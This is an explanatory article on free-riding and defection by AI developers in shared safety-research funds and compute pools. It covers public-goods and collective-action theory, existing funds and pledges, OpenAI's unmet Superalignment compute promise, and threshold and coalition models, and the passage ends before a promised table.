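# Free-riding and defection in shared funds and compute pools among AI developers

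## What are pooled schemes among AI developers, and what counts as defecting?

A pooled scheme, or pool, is an arrangement in which several AI developers put money or computing power into a common purpose. Computing power, or "compute", is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which a company can donate much as it donates cash. The purpose is usually safety research, meaning work on how to test AI systems, keep them under control and stop people from misusing them. A developer that has agreed to contribute is a member. A few such schemes exist, and people have proposed much larger ones.

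In every pool, the results help everyone, but each member has to contribute its own money or compute, so it has some reason to give less than it promised. In a large pool, a member may also think that one missing contribution will make little difference. Whether that is true depends on what "large" means and on what the member has failed to do.

### Safety research as a public good

A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one party's use leaves no less for others. Economists call these properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. National defence has both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, because an army cannot protect one household without also protecting its neighbours, and protecting the neighbours takes nothing from the household. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, since the cinema can turn people away, and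 economists call this kind of good a club good.

Scientific ideas are usually public goods, but the machines that embody them are not, because an owner can keep others from using them. AI safety work divides in the same way. If a company publishes a test that reveals when a model is hiding what it can do, every rival can use the test, the company still has it, and the public is slightly safer. The chips that ran the experiments are not a public good, because while they run a safety experiment they cannot train a product.

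How much outsiders benefit depends largely on whether findings are published. A company can keep a finding secret or patent it, at least for a while. A pool that shares its findings only among members therefore produces something closer to a club good, so outsiders get only what leaks out and any general fall in risk that results.

Public goods are hard to fund because of the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that tend to produce it: what each party gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a contribution probably costs the giver more than the giver gets back from it, and one party's choice has little effect on what the others do. A developer in that position can reason that if the others pay, it will have the research anyway, and if they do not, its own money will not buy the research. The third condition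 is doubtful for a handful of AI companies, because if one of five stops paying, the other four will probably notice and may change what they do.

### How AI safety came to look like a collective action problem

Writers on AI applied this reasoning to safety spending in general before anyone applied it to pools. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they would like. In their account, a company that cuts testing moves faster and improves its expected place in the race, which gives its rivals a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting serves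 it better.

They analysed the problem as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. Write *a* for a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects against a cooperator, and *d* when both defect. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating, then cooperation is the better bet when

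$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Their five factors favouring cooperation correspond to the five letters. Carried over to a pool, they look like this:

- High Trust (a high *p*): a member expects the others to deliver.
- Shared Upside (a high *a*): a fully paid pool produces research that the members value.
- Low Exposure (a *b* that is not too bad): a member that pays while others hold back does not lose much by it.
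- Low Advantage (a low *c*): a member gains little by keeping its money or chips while the others pay.
- Shared Downside (a low *d*): everyone fares badly if nobody pays.

Trust alone cannot make cooperating the better choice if defecting has the higher payoff both when the other company cooperates (*c* above *a*) and when it does not (*d* above *b*). In that case, no value of *p* makes the inequality true, and the payoffs have to change.

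The inequality also leaves out the harm a defection does to the other company, because it includes only the decision-maker's own payoffs. That harm can restrain a defector who cares about it, or whose victim can respond, but both restraints may be weaker when the harm is small. Because the game has only two players, it cannot show how either restraint changes as membership grows.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged other simplifications. Real cooperation comes in degrees, a company may underinvest unintentionally, and a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. They also thought a one-shot game was too pessimistic, since companies that interact repeatedly have reason to build trust and avoid retaliation.

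Two years later Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum connected the AI debate to the wider social science of collective action. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, de Neufville (2021) separated cases where individual and group interests mostly align, such as agreeing on a common platform, from cases where they conflict, such as a race. A pool falls largely into the second group. He added that interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, because only those who pay can use it and one member's use leaves no less for the others. By that logic a members-only pool would have less trouble collecting its dues, but it would also do less for safety, since a company outside the pool could not use a finding that might prevent an accident.

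*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford analysis by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that safety knowledge often behaves as a public good, while the compute, funding and specialist talent that produce it are rivalrous and excludable. This distinction matters most for pools because companies that join one have to turn something they own outright into something nobody owns. The paper acknowledges that framing safety as a public good could blur the responsibility of the few developers who create most of the risk, and that companies that must share their advances may invest less in them.

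### A fund, a compute pledge, a shared bill

The simplest pool is a fund that makes grants. Members pay in cash, and a selection body chooses which researchers receive it. Cash is easy to count, and a late payment shows up in the accounts.

In a compute pool, members promise chip time to researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists shared compute among the ways laboratories could work together, on the grounds that it would speed up intensive safety testing and help smaller laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's public models, but this was an exchange of services rather than a pool, because neither put anything into a common stock. Compute is harder to value than cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a donation of compute to British safety and security researchers, valued at $250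 million over five years and delivered through cloud companies. A pool with several such donors, rather than one, would need a common way to value what each gave.

Under joint liability, by contrast, most of the money moves only after something has gone wrong. Members agree to share the cost of damage that any one of them causes, perhaps through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Paying a victim is not a public good, but an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to fund research that prevents them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments required AI firms to join a mutual, they would in effect be requiring them to join a joint venture in safety research. It concedes that insurers would have little reason to fund speculative techniques with no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. A member defects when it refuses to pay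 its share of the bill. It may also take bigger risks because others will help pay for the damage, though that breaks no promise unless the pool sets safety standards.

### Free-riding and defection

Free-riding is benefiting from what a pool produces without contributing a share. Defection is a member's failure to contribute all or part of what it agreed to. A developer that never joined and downloads the pool's published findings is free-riding, but it has broken no agreement. A member that sends half of what it agreed to has defected and is also free-riding on the others. If every member defaults, all have defected but none is free-riding, because there is no research to benefit from. The difference matters in practice because a pool can hold only its members to its terms.

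Not contributing at all is the crudest form of defection and the easiest to see. Contributing late is less conspicuous and can do nearly as much damage, since research on how to control a model is worth much less once the model has been in use for a year. An example from within a single company is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to that and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. One of Kahn's sources said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four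 years, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing for three years and still been on schedule.

That was one firm's promise to its own staff. A pool with the same loose wording would have the problem once for every member.

A member can also deliver its compute on time but supply poor quality. An older chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so a company that pledges chip-hours has an incentive to supply its oldest chips. It also gives up little by offering off-peak hours, when the chips might otherwise stand idle, but a researcher whose experiment has to stop whenever customers return cannot do much with those hours. If the pledge is in dollars instead, its value depends on how the compute is priced, and a company that values idle machines at its full retail rate can report a large gift that cost it very little.

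A member can also defect by relabelling, which means counting work it had already planned as its contribution. This is hard to catch because safety work and ordinary product work overlap. Blomquist and colleagues list some safety activities that outsiders can distinguish from making a model more capable, such as testing protocols and incident response procedures. Others are hard to separate from capability work, including reliability improvements that also make the product perform better. They warn of "safety-washing", the use of safety language to describe advances in capability. A company that would have made its model more reliable anyway, to help sell it, could count the whole project as its contribution to the pool.

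In the last form, a member makes its full contribution to the pool but cuts its own safety budget by the same amount, so the pool's accounts show no shortfall. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a laboratory as dividing its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether extra safety compute should come out of the customers' share or the capability share. A member that takes its contribution from its in-house safety research draws on neither, and the total amount of safety research stays the same. The research may reach more people if the pool publishes and the member did not. This counts as defection if members agreed to add to what they already spent on safety, but not if they agreed only to contribute a sum.

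Most of these are partial defections. A member's shortfall is the gap between what it owed and what it delivered, and honest people could disagree about its size, especially when the contribution is compute.

### Large in money or large in members

In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly manage it, even if the meadow is no larger, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

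People who call a pool "large" often run the two together. Take a pool that should collect $1 billion a year in equal shares:

| Members | Each owes | One member withholds | Share of the pool lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 million | all of it | 20% |
| 5 | $200 million | 5% of it | 1% |
| 100 | $10 million | all of it | 1% |
| 100 | $10 million | 5% of it | 0.05% |

Collecting more money would not change the last column. If the five-member pool collected $10 billion, one default would still remove a fifth of it. A defection does little harm to each of the other members only if the pool has many members, the shortfall is small, or most of the harm falls on the public.

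Only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, the most capable models, so a defecting pool member would have few others to hide among. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of laboratories that publish their research and work from a common frontier. Its main calibration has three laboratories, so each one's input counts for a third of the average that advances the frontier. The model concerns research in general rather than a safety pool, but the same division applies to any pool with three equal members. Admitting dozens of start-ups would change little if the same few companies still supplied nearly all the money and chips.

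The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes the economist Mancur Olson's claim that self-interested people will not act for their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" or something compels them. Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* sorts groups partly by whether anyone would notice a missing contribution, according to unsigned study notes on Wikisum. In a "latent" group nobody would, while in an "intermediate" group the supply of the good visibly drops or its cost visibly rises. Five frontier developers would form an intermediate group when it comes to outright default. If one of them had enough at stake to pay for the research alone, the five would be a "privileged" group, and the research might survive the others' default.

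Members might have trouble telling a small shortfall from an honest disagreement over accounting. If one of five members with equal shares delivers 95% of what it owes, the pool loses 1%, the same as when one of a hundred pays nothing. Old chips, generous pricing and a little relabelling can all produce a gap of that size.

The public's share of the harm is probably large as well. Askell and colleagues point out that damage from AI may fall on third parties, may be too diffuse to pin on one company, may exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and may reach future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that five members are each due to pay $200 million into a pool, and that each dollar of its research averts five dollars of expected damage, of which each member would have borne ten cents and the public $4.50. A member that withholds its entire contribution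 then costs each of the other four $20 million, a tenth of what each of them pays in, and costs the public $900 million. Withholding only 5% costs each of the other four $1 million and the public $45 million.

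## What shared funds and compute pledges exist, and what holds members to them?

Existing schemes are far smaller than the $1 billion pool in that example. Several developers have paid into two grant funds, and NVIDIA has promised computing time on its own. Six companies have signed a safety accord at the White House, and three of them are planning a standards body that would need regular funding. None of these schemes has a published penalty for a company that fails to deliver. Members are held to their word mostly by the prospect of embarrassment, which depends on someone noticing that they failed to deliver.

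### Two grant funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Its other backers are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of the most capable models and to develop ways for outsiders to test them. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The fund totals over $10 million according to the Forum's web page *AI Safety Fund*, and $12 million according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

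In both places the Forum names the backers but not how much each gave. The four companies may have paid equal shares, or the philanthropists may have given most of the money. If a company had promised $3 million and sent $2 million, nobody outside would know. The Forum describes no penalty for paying late or not at all.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing and the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages the money they gave. The Forum's board has one executive each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a founder still owed something, one of that company's executives would therefore help decide whether to press for it. The Forum asks companies that want to join for "clear intentions to contribute", but doesn't specify an amount or say whether the contribution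 should be money or work.

Most of the pledged money evidently arrived, which counts in the founders' favour, so there may be little left to default on. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. Even on the higher estimate of the fund's size, less than $3 million remains, which the Forum plans to spend on a few narrow projects.

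Amazon and Meta are a mild case of free-riding. Both belong to the Forum, but it does not list either as a supporter of the fund. One of the fund's grants helped pay for a set of 322 questions that tests whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The Forum says the test is now available to safety teams, regulators and academics, so Amazon and Meta can presumably use it on the same terms as the companies that paid. Using it would break no promise, because joining the Forum did not oblige them to pay into the fund.

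The Alignment Project is larger, and a government body runs it. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The project's early partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Canadian and British public bodies, and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and four others joined later, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

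The Institute gives a figure for only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the total. The project had at least fifteen partners, but it would still have lost that fifth if OpenAI alone had failed to pay. A default by one of the other partners might have reduced the total far less, but the Institute doesn't give the figures needed to tell.

OpenAI reports in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant is $7.5 million and that Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner, is helping to administer it. OpenAI has no say in which projects are funded. The Institute had already vetted the proposals, and the grant let it fund more of them in that round. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the grant is enough for at least five of the largest or more than a hundred of the smallest.

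This arrangement gives some protection against default, though apparently not by design. The Institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications and published the list of winners. If a large backer withdrew after that, particular researchers would lose grants they were expecting and would have every reason to complain. Withdrawing before the selection would do as much financial damage, but no applicant could be sure of having lost a grant. Neither the Institute nor OpenAI gives payment dates or describes a penalty.

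### NVIDIA's donation of computing time

NVIDIA's pledge is much larger than either fund and comes from a single donor. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported it on 14 October 2026. In its release, NVIDIA promises $50 million of compute a year for five years. Most is for the wider British research community, and an unstated share is for work with Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. NVIDIA will pay for time on machines in Britain owned by cloud companies in its partner programme.

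When NVIDIA made the announcement, it had not yet settled which companies would provide the compute, the technical set-up or the commercial terms. How much research the money buys will depend on those terms. For example, if an hour on one chip cost $4 at list price and $2 at a bulk discount (both invented prices), $50 million would buy 12.5 million hours at list price or 25 million at the discount. NVIDIA could report either as full delivery.

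The release ends with a legal notice that classes the value, timing and delivery of the compute as expectations that may prove wrong, and disclaims any obligation to update them. Listed American companies routinely attach such notices to announcements, so this one does not suggest that NVIDIA intends to back out. But it would make it hard to hold the company to a figure based on the release, and researchers will have to rely on whatever contracts follow.

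NVIDIA does have its own reasons to deliver. Some of the research will use its OpenShell software, and the money will go to cloud companies that are already its business partners. A donor that gets some of its gift back as business gives up less by keeping its promise than a cash donor does. NVIDIA also made the pledge publicly alongside British ministers, who would notice if the machines never appeared but might be slower to complain about a shortfall because they praised the gift themselves. No other company has pledged anything alongside NVIDIA, so no fellow member could respond to a shortfall by withholding its own contribution.

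### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger pledge to its Superalignment team, 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and broke it. The pledge involved no other company, but it helps show how much the wording of a compute pledge can leave open to interpretation.

A hypothetical company has 100 chips in the first year, when it makes the promise. The number doubles every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. The figures below, all invented, show how many chips the safety team would have each year under four interpretations of "20%".

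| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original chips, throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's use of them, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous interpretation gives the team fifteen times as much as the least generous ones. OpenAI's wording rules out that interpretation, but someone who remembered only "20% of OpenAI's compute" might well have expected it. Even in the first row, the twenty chips fall from a fifth of the company's stock in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

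"Secured" is ambiguous too, since it could mean only chips already running or also include chips the company had ordered and would receive years later.

The promise covered four years, ending in July 2027. If it is read as allowing most of the compute to come late in that period, OpenAI could still technically keep it, although the team that was to use the compute no longer exists. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it said it was investing heavily in its own alignment research but gave no figure for the compute involved.

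The Superalignment team could also do little to enforce anything, because it depended on the managers who were refusing it chips. In a pool with several donors, each would at least answer to the others, but they would first have to agree on which row of the table they had signed up to.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's current term for AI.) The Accord involves no common fund, but its signatories include most of the companies that a large pool would need. The White House's December statement on the Accord listed Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.

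Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the accord's terms. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should oversee the arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which raises antitrust questions.

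Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, counted 308 words in the document, with "should" throughout and no consequences for a company that ignored it. It argued that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, they could keep most of the promise by carrying on as before, much as a pool member can relabel work it had already planned as a contribution. The article makes this point while accusing the companies of writing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and it doesn't examine the six companies' arrangements individually.

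The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce its plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

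These dates make some failures easier to see. A company that has no auditor on 1 January has missed a deadline, whereas it could have argued for years about whether it was doing what it "should". But a company could also hire an auditor on time and then give it very little to do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

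A company's willingness to sign a statement is a poor guide to whether it will pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House event in September but did not sign the Accord. Both companies have still helped fund the Alignment Project, and Microsoft has also paid into the AI Safety Fund. Meta signed the Accord but is not on either fund's published list of backers.

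The signatories differ again for the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments and ten AI companies backed in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warning of problems, but did not make clear how anyone would enforce these promises.

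### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A standards body could turn voluntary promises of this kind into regular dues. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the compute for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. If the companies follow his proposal, they will fund a pool of money and compute that needs topping up every year. Neither of the two grant funds has announced a similar arrangement.

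The three companies modelled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and in early December that deadline had not yet passed. According to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the body would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release.

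The Authority's founders were still debating whether it should test models itself. Some thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. Their decision will largely determine the size of the dues, because writing guidelines takes a modest staff, while testing the largest models takes a great deal of compute.

Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not said what powers the Authority would have over a member that broke its rules. They originally wanted federal oversight, which might have provided such powers. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the White House told the companies to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

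Meta was one obstacle to that consensus. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the Accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, so Meta evidently did not oppose common standards as such. The Accord does not call for contributions or set up an organisation with authority over its signatories, and either difference might explain why Meta accepted the Accord but opposed the standards body.

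The Canadian developer Cohere objected openly. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies that stay outside the Authority would owe it nothing but would still share in any public trust or safety it produced. If the White House keeps insisting on consensus, a large company can do more damage by objecting than by failing to pay, because the other members could cover its dues but could not act without its agreement.

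### The sums against revenue

The table compares the existing contributions with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It converts the Alignment Project's total to dollars at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant.

| Contribution | Approximate value | Share of Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
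|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 0.04% |
| AI Safety Fund, all backers together | $10 million | 0.06% |
| Alignment Project, all backers together | $36 million | 0.21% |
| One year of NVIDIA's pledge | $50 million | 0.29% |

At that rate Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 78 minutes. It still made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, but paying for the entire AI Safety Fund by itself would have increased that loss by less than 2%.

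A company that defaulted on sums like these would save too little to affect its plans, and it would risk bad press. Paying may even leave it better off, since a grant of a few million dollars brings favourable publicity and some goodwill from governments. The AI Safety Fund's success in collecting its money is therefore evidence of goodwill among its founders, but it is little evidence of how they would behave if keeping a promise meant delaying a product.

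Even the hypothetical $1 billion pool might not test them that way. A one-fifth share would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue if the third quarter were typical. A promise to give a fixed share of a company's compute would be much harder to keep, because the company uses the same chips to train its next model and serve its customers. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests it badly wanted more compute. Of the promises described here, only OpenAI's 20% pledge clearly required a sacrifice on that scale, and the team reportedly never received the promised compute. That is a single case, and OpenAI had no partners checking whether it delivered.

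## When does it pay a developer to defect?

When OpenAI withheld chips from its Superalignment team, it kept the chips but lost whatever the team would have discovered with them. A pool member that withholds its contribution makes a similar trade, except that most of the loss falls on others. The usual economic model for comparing this gain and loss is the linear public goods game, in which each dollar added to the pool produces the same benefit however much is already there.

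### What a defector keeps and what it gives up

Write *c* for the amount a member owes and *m* for the per-member return, which is what one member gets back from each dollar that anyone puts into the pool. A member that pays spends *c* and gets back *mc* as a result. If it defects, it saves *c* and gives up *mc*, so its gain is

$$c - mc = c(1-m).$$

Defecting pays whenever *m*, the amount a member gets back from each dollar it contributes, is less than 1. The pool is still worth having for the members as a group if all *n* of them together get back more than a dollar for each dollar contributed, which means *nm* must be greater than 1.

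This second condition can easily fail for safety research. In the earlier five-member example, the members together got back only 50 cents on the dollar, so they would have lost money even if all of them had paid. Members of a pool like that need some other motive to pay, such as pressure from governments.

In a more favourable case, again with invented figures, each member of a pool owes $100 million a year, and each dollar contributed yields $2.70 in benefits, which the members share equally. The benefits might include avoided accidents and tests that members no longer have to develop themselves. *m* is 45 cents with six members and 4.5 cents with sixty.

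| If one member pays nothing | 6 members | 60 members |
|---|---|---|
| It saves | $100 million | $100 million |
| It gives up | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| Its gain | $55 million | $95.5 million |
| Each other member loses | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| The other members together lose | $225 million | $265.5 million |

In the larger pool, the defector does more total damage to the other members because it bears less of the loss itself, but that damage is spread more thinly among them. The missing $100 million would have produced $270 million in benefits in either pool, so after subtracting the $100 million that the defector saves, the members as a whole, including the defector, are $170 million worse off.

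Smaller defections work the same way. A member that withholds 5% gains $2.75 million in the six-member pool, while each of the other members loses $2.25 million. In the sixty-member pool, it gains about $4.8 million and each of the others loses $225,000.

In the linear game, the gain from defecting is also the same whether all the other members pay or none of them do. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) describes this result as well known. Trust alone therefore cannot make Askell and colleagues' inequality favour cooperation in this game, because a member that trusts its partners expects more research, but the same extra amount whether or not it pays.

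The figures for sixty members assume that the benefits are a fixed sum to divide. If the research were completely non-rival, *m* would still be 45 cents and each dollar contributed would yield $27 in total. A defector would gain $55 million and cost each of the other 59 members $45 million, and adding members would not reduce the harm to each one.

Which assumption fits better depends on what the members value. A published test of whether a model can help make a weapon is just as useful to each developer however many others use it. But if the main benefit is avoiding a scandal or a ban that would hurt the whole industry, each developer's benefit depends on how much business it has to lose. Each company would have less at stake if sixty shared the market than if six did. The fixed-sum assumption seems more accurate for AI developers, especially if the extra members are start-ups, but it probably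 overstates the effect.

### Olson on small and large groups

Under Olson's test, a member will pay for a collective good alone only if its share of the group's benefit exceeds the cost divided by the group's total benefit. Here that ratio is $1 to $2.70, or 37%. An equal share is 17% of the benefit in the six-member pool and 1.7% in the sixty-member pool, so no member would pay alone in either.

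Real developers would not all benefit equally, though. If one of the six had 40% of the benefits, perhaps because it had the most customers to lose, it would get back $1.08 from each dollar it contributed, so it would pay regardless of what the others did. The other five would get back about 32 cents each and could each gain about $68 million by defecting. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. In a safety pool, the same tendency would make the largest developer the most dependable member and give the smaller ones a reason to let it pay.

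In an intermediate group, where the others would notice a missing payment, a member might keep paying for fear that the others would stop too, but Olson thought no general prediction was possible. In a latent group, where nobody would notice, he expected members to provide no collective good without coercion or a separate reward for those who pay.

In the example, members already have an incentive to defect when there are six of them. Increasing the number to sixty adds $40.5 million to the defector's gain but reduces the loss to each other member by nine-tenths. A company that loses $45 million because a partner paid nothing will want to know why, whereas one that loses $4.5 million may blame a disappointing year for research. The number of members therefore affects how the others respond at least as much as it affects what the defector saves, particularly if the members deal with one another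 year after year.

*Group size paradox* (Pecorino, 2025) describes the large literature that grew out of Olson's conclusion, including the idea that small groups with concentrated interests tend to defeat large groups with diffuse ones in politics. But Olson's conclusion does not always hold. In experiments by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018), groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small groups did.

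Olson also acknowledged that whether members notice a defection depends on the group's arrangements as well as its size, since a group can publicise who has contributed. Sixty developers that published their contributions might find a defector more easily than six that kept them secret.

### When one payment decides the outcome

Many kinds of research can continue on a smaller scale with less money. The Alignment Project, for example, could make fewer grants if it lost one of its smaller backers. But a testing centre or a very large experiment may need a minimum sum, and the members get nothing if the pool falls short of it. Economists call such a project a threshold public good, and a member is pivotal if its payment decides whether the pool reaches the threshold.

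Suppose the six members want a testing centre that costs $600 million a year and is worth $270 million to each of them. If the other five have paid, the sixth can pay $100 million and come out $170 million ahead, or keep its money and have no centre. Defecting gained it $55 million before, but now leaves it $170 million worse off. But if even one of the others is going to default, the sixth would waste $100 million by paying. The two stable outcomes are that everybody pays or nobody does.

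In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed games of this type, in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing. They found that an equilibrium always exists in which exactly the efficient number of players contribute, whether or not players get refunds when the group falls short. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change on its own.

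The difficulty lies in knowing whether one's own payment will be pivotal. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, an experimental study, says that the benefit of contributing depends on the value of the good and the probability of being pivotal. Without refunds, a member should pay for the testing centre if

$$\text{chance of being pivotal} \times 270 > 100,$$

which means that the chance must exceed 37%.

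If each member thinks every other member is 95% likely to pay, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five of the others pay is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, which is high enough to make paying worthwhile. Now suppose sixty members want a $6 billion centre that is also worth $270 million to each. The chance that all 59 others pay is only about 5%, so none of them should pay. To reach the 37% chance that would justify paying, they would need to consider each other more than 98% reliable, whereas six members need only 82%. Each member's share of the price and the centre's value to each member are the same in both cases, but the larger group has more members who might not pay.

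A margin for error creates a different problem. If the six-member centre could run on five payments, a member's payment would decide whether it ran only if exactly four of the other five paid. When each member is 95% likely to pay, the chance of that is 20%, too low to justify paying. In the stable outcome, exactly five members pay and the sixth uses the centre for free, and every member would prefer to be the one who doesn't pay.

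The experimental evidence is not very encouraging. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) found that players in a one-off game often failed to coordinate, and that thresholds imposed by the experimenters were ineffective at best and often made things worse. This held for various thresholds and refund rates. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) describes two experiments from the 1980s in which each person in a group of seven chose whether to give up $5 for a public good. In both, groups succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three. AI companies can talk to one another and sign contracts before they contribute, which ought to help, but each company in a large pool would still have to be confident about all the others.

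A threshold also does little to deter small defections unless it is unusually strict. If one member sent 5% less than it owed, leaving a testing centre with $595 million instead of the $600 million it expected, the centre would probably still open, perhaps with fewer staff.

### Who stays when each member is free to leave

Developers may also refuse to sign, or withdraw openly. Economists have studied this most thoroughly for environmental treaties, because no higher authority can make a country join one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than countries would without one.

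The central idea is a stable coalition, which no member wants to leave (internal stability) and no outsider wants to join (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still uses these two conditions to determine how large an agreement can get.

Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, describe a version that closely fits the pool. Each player first announces whether it will join the coalition. Members then vote on whether they will all contribute, and because they are identical, they choose whatever is best for the coalition as a whole. Non-members contribute nothing but still get the benefits.

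In the linear example, a dollar from a coalition of *k* members is worth *km* dollars to the coalition. It will contribute only if *km* is at least 1, that is, if

$$k \ge \frac{1}{m}.$$

When *m* is 0.45, 1/*m* is about 2.2, so the coalition needs at least three members. The table shows what happens in a six-member pool as companies leave.

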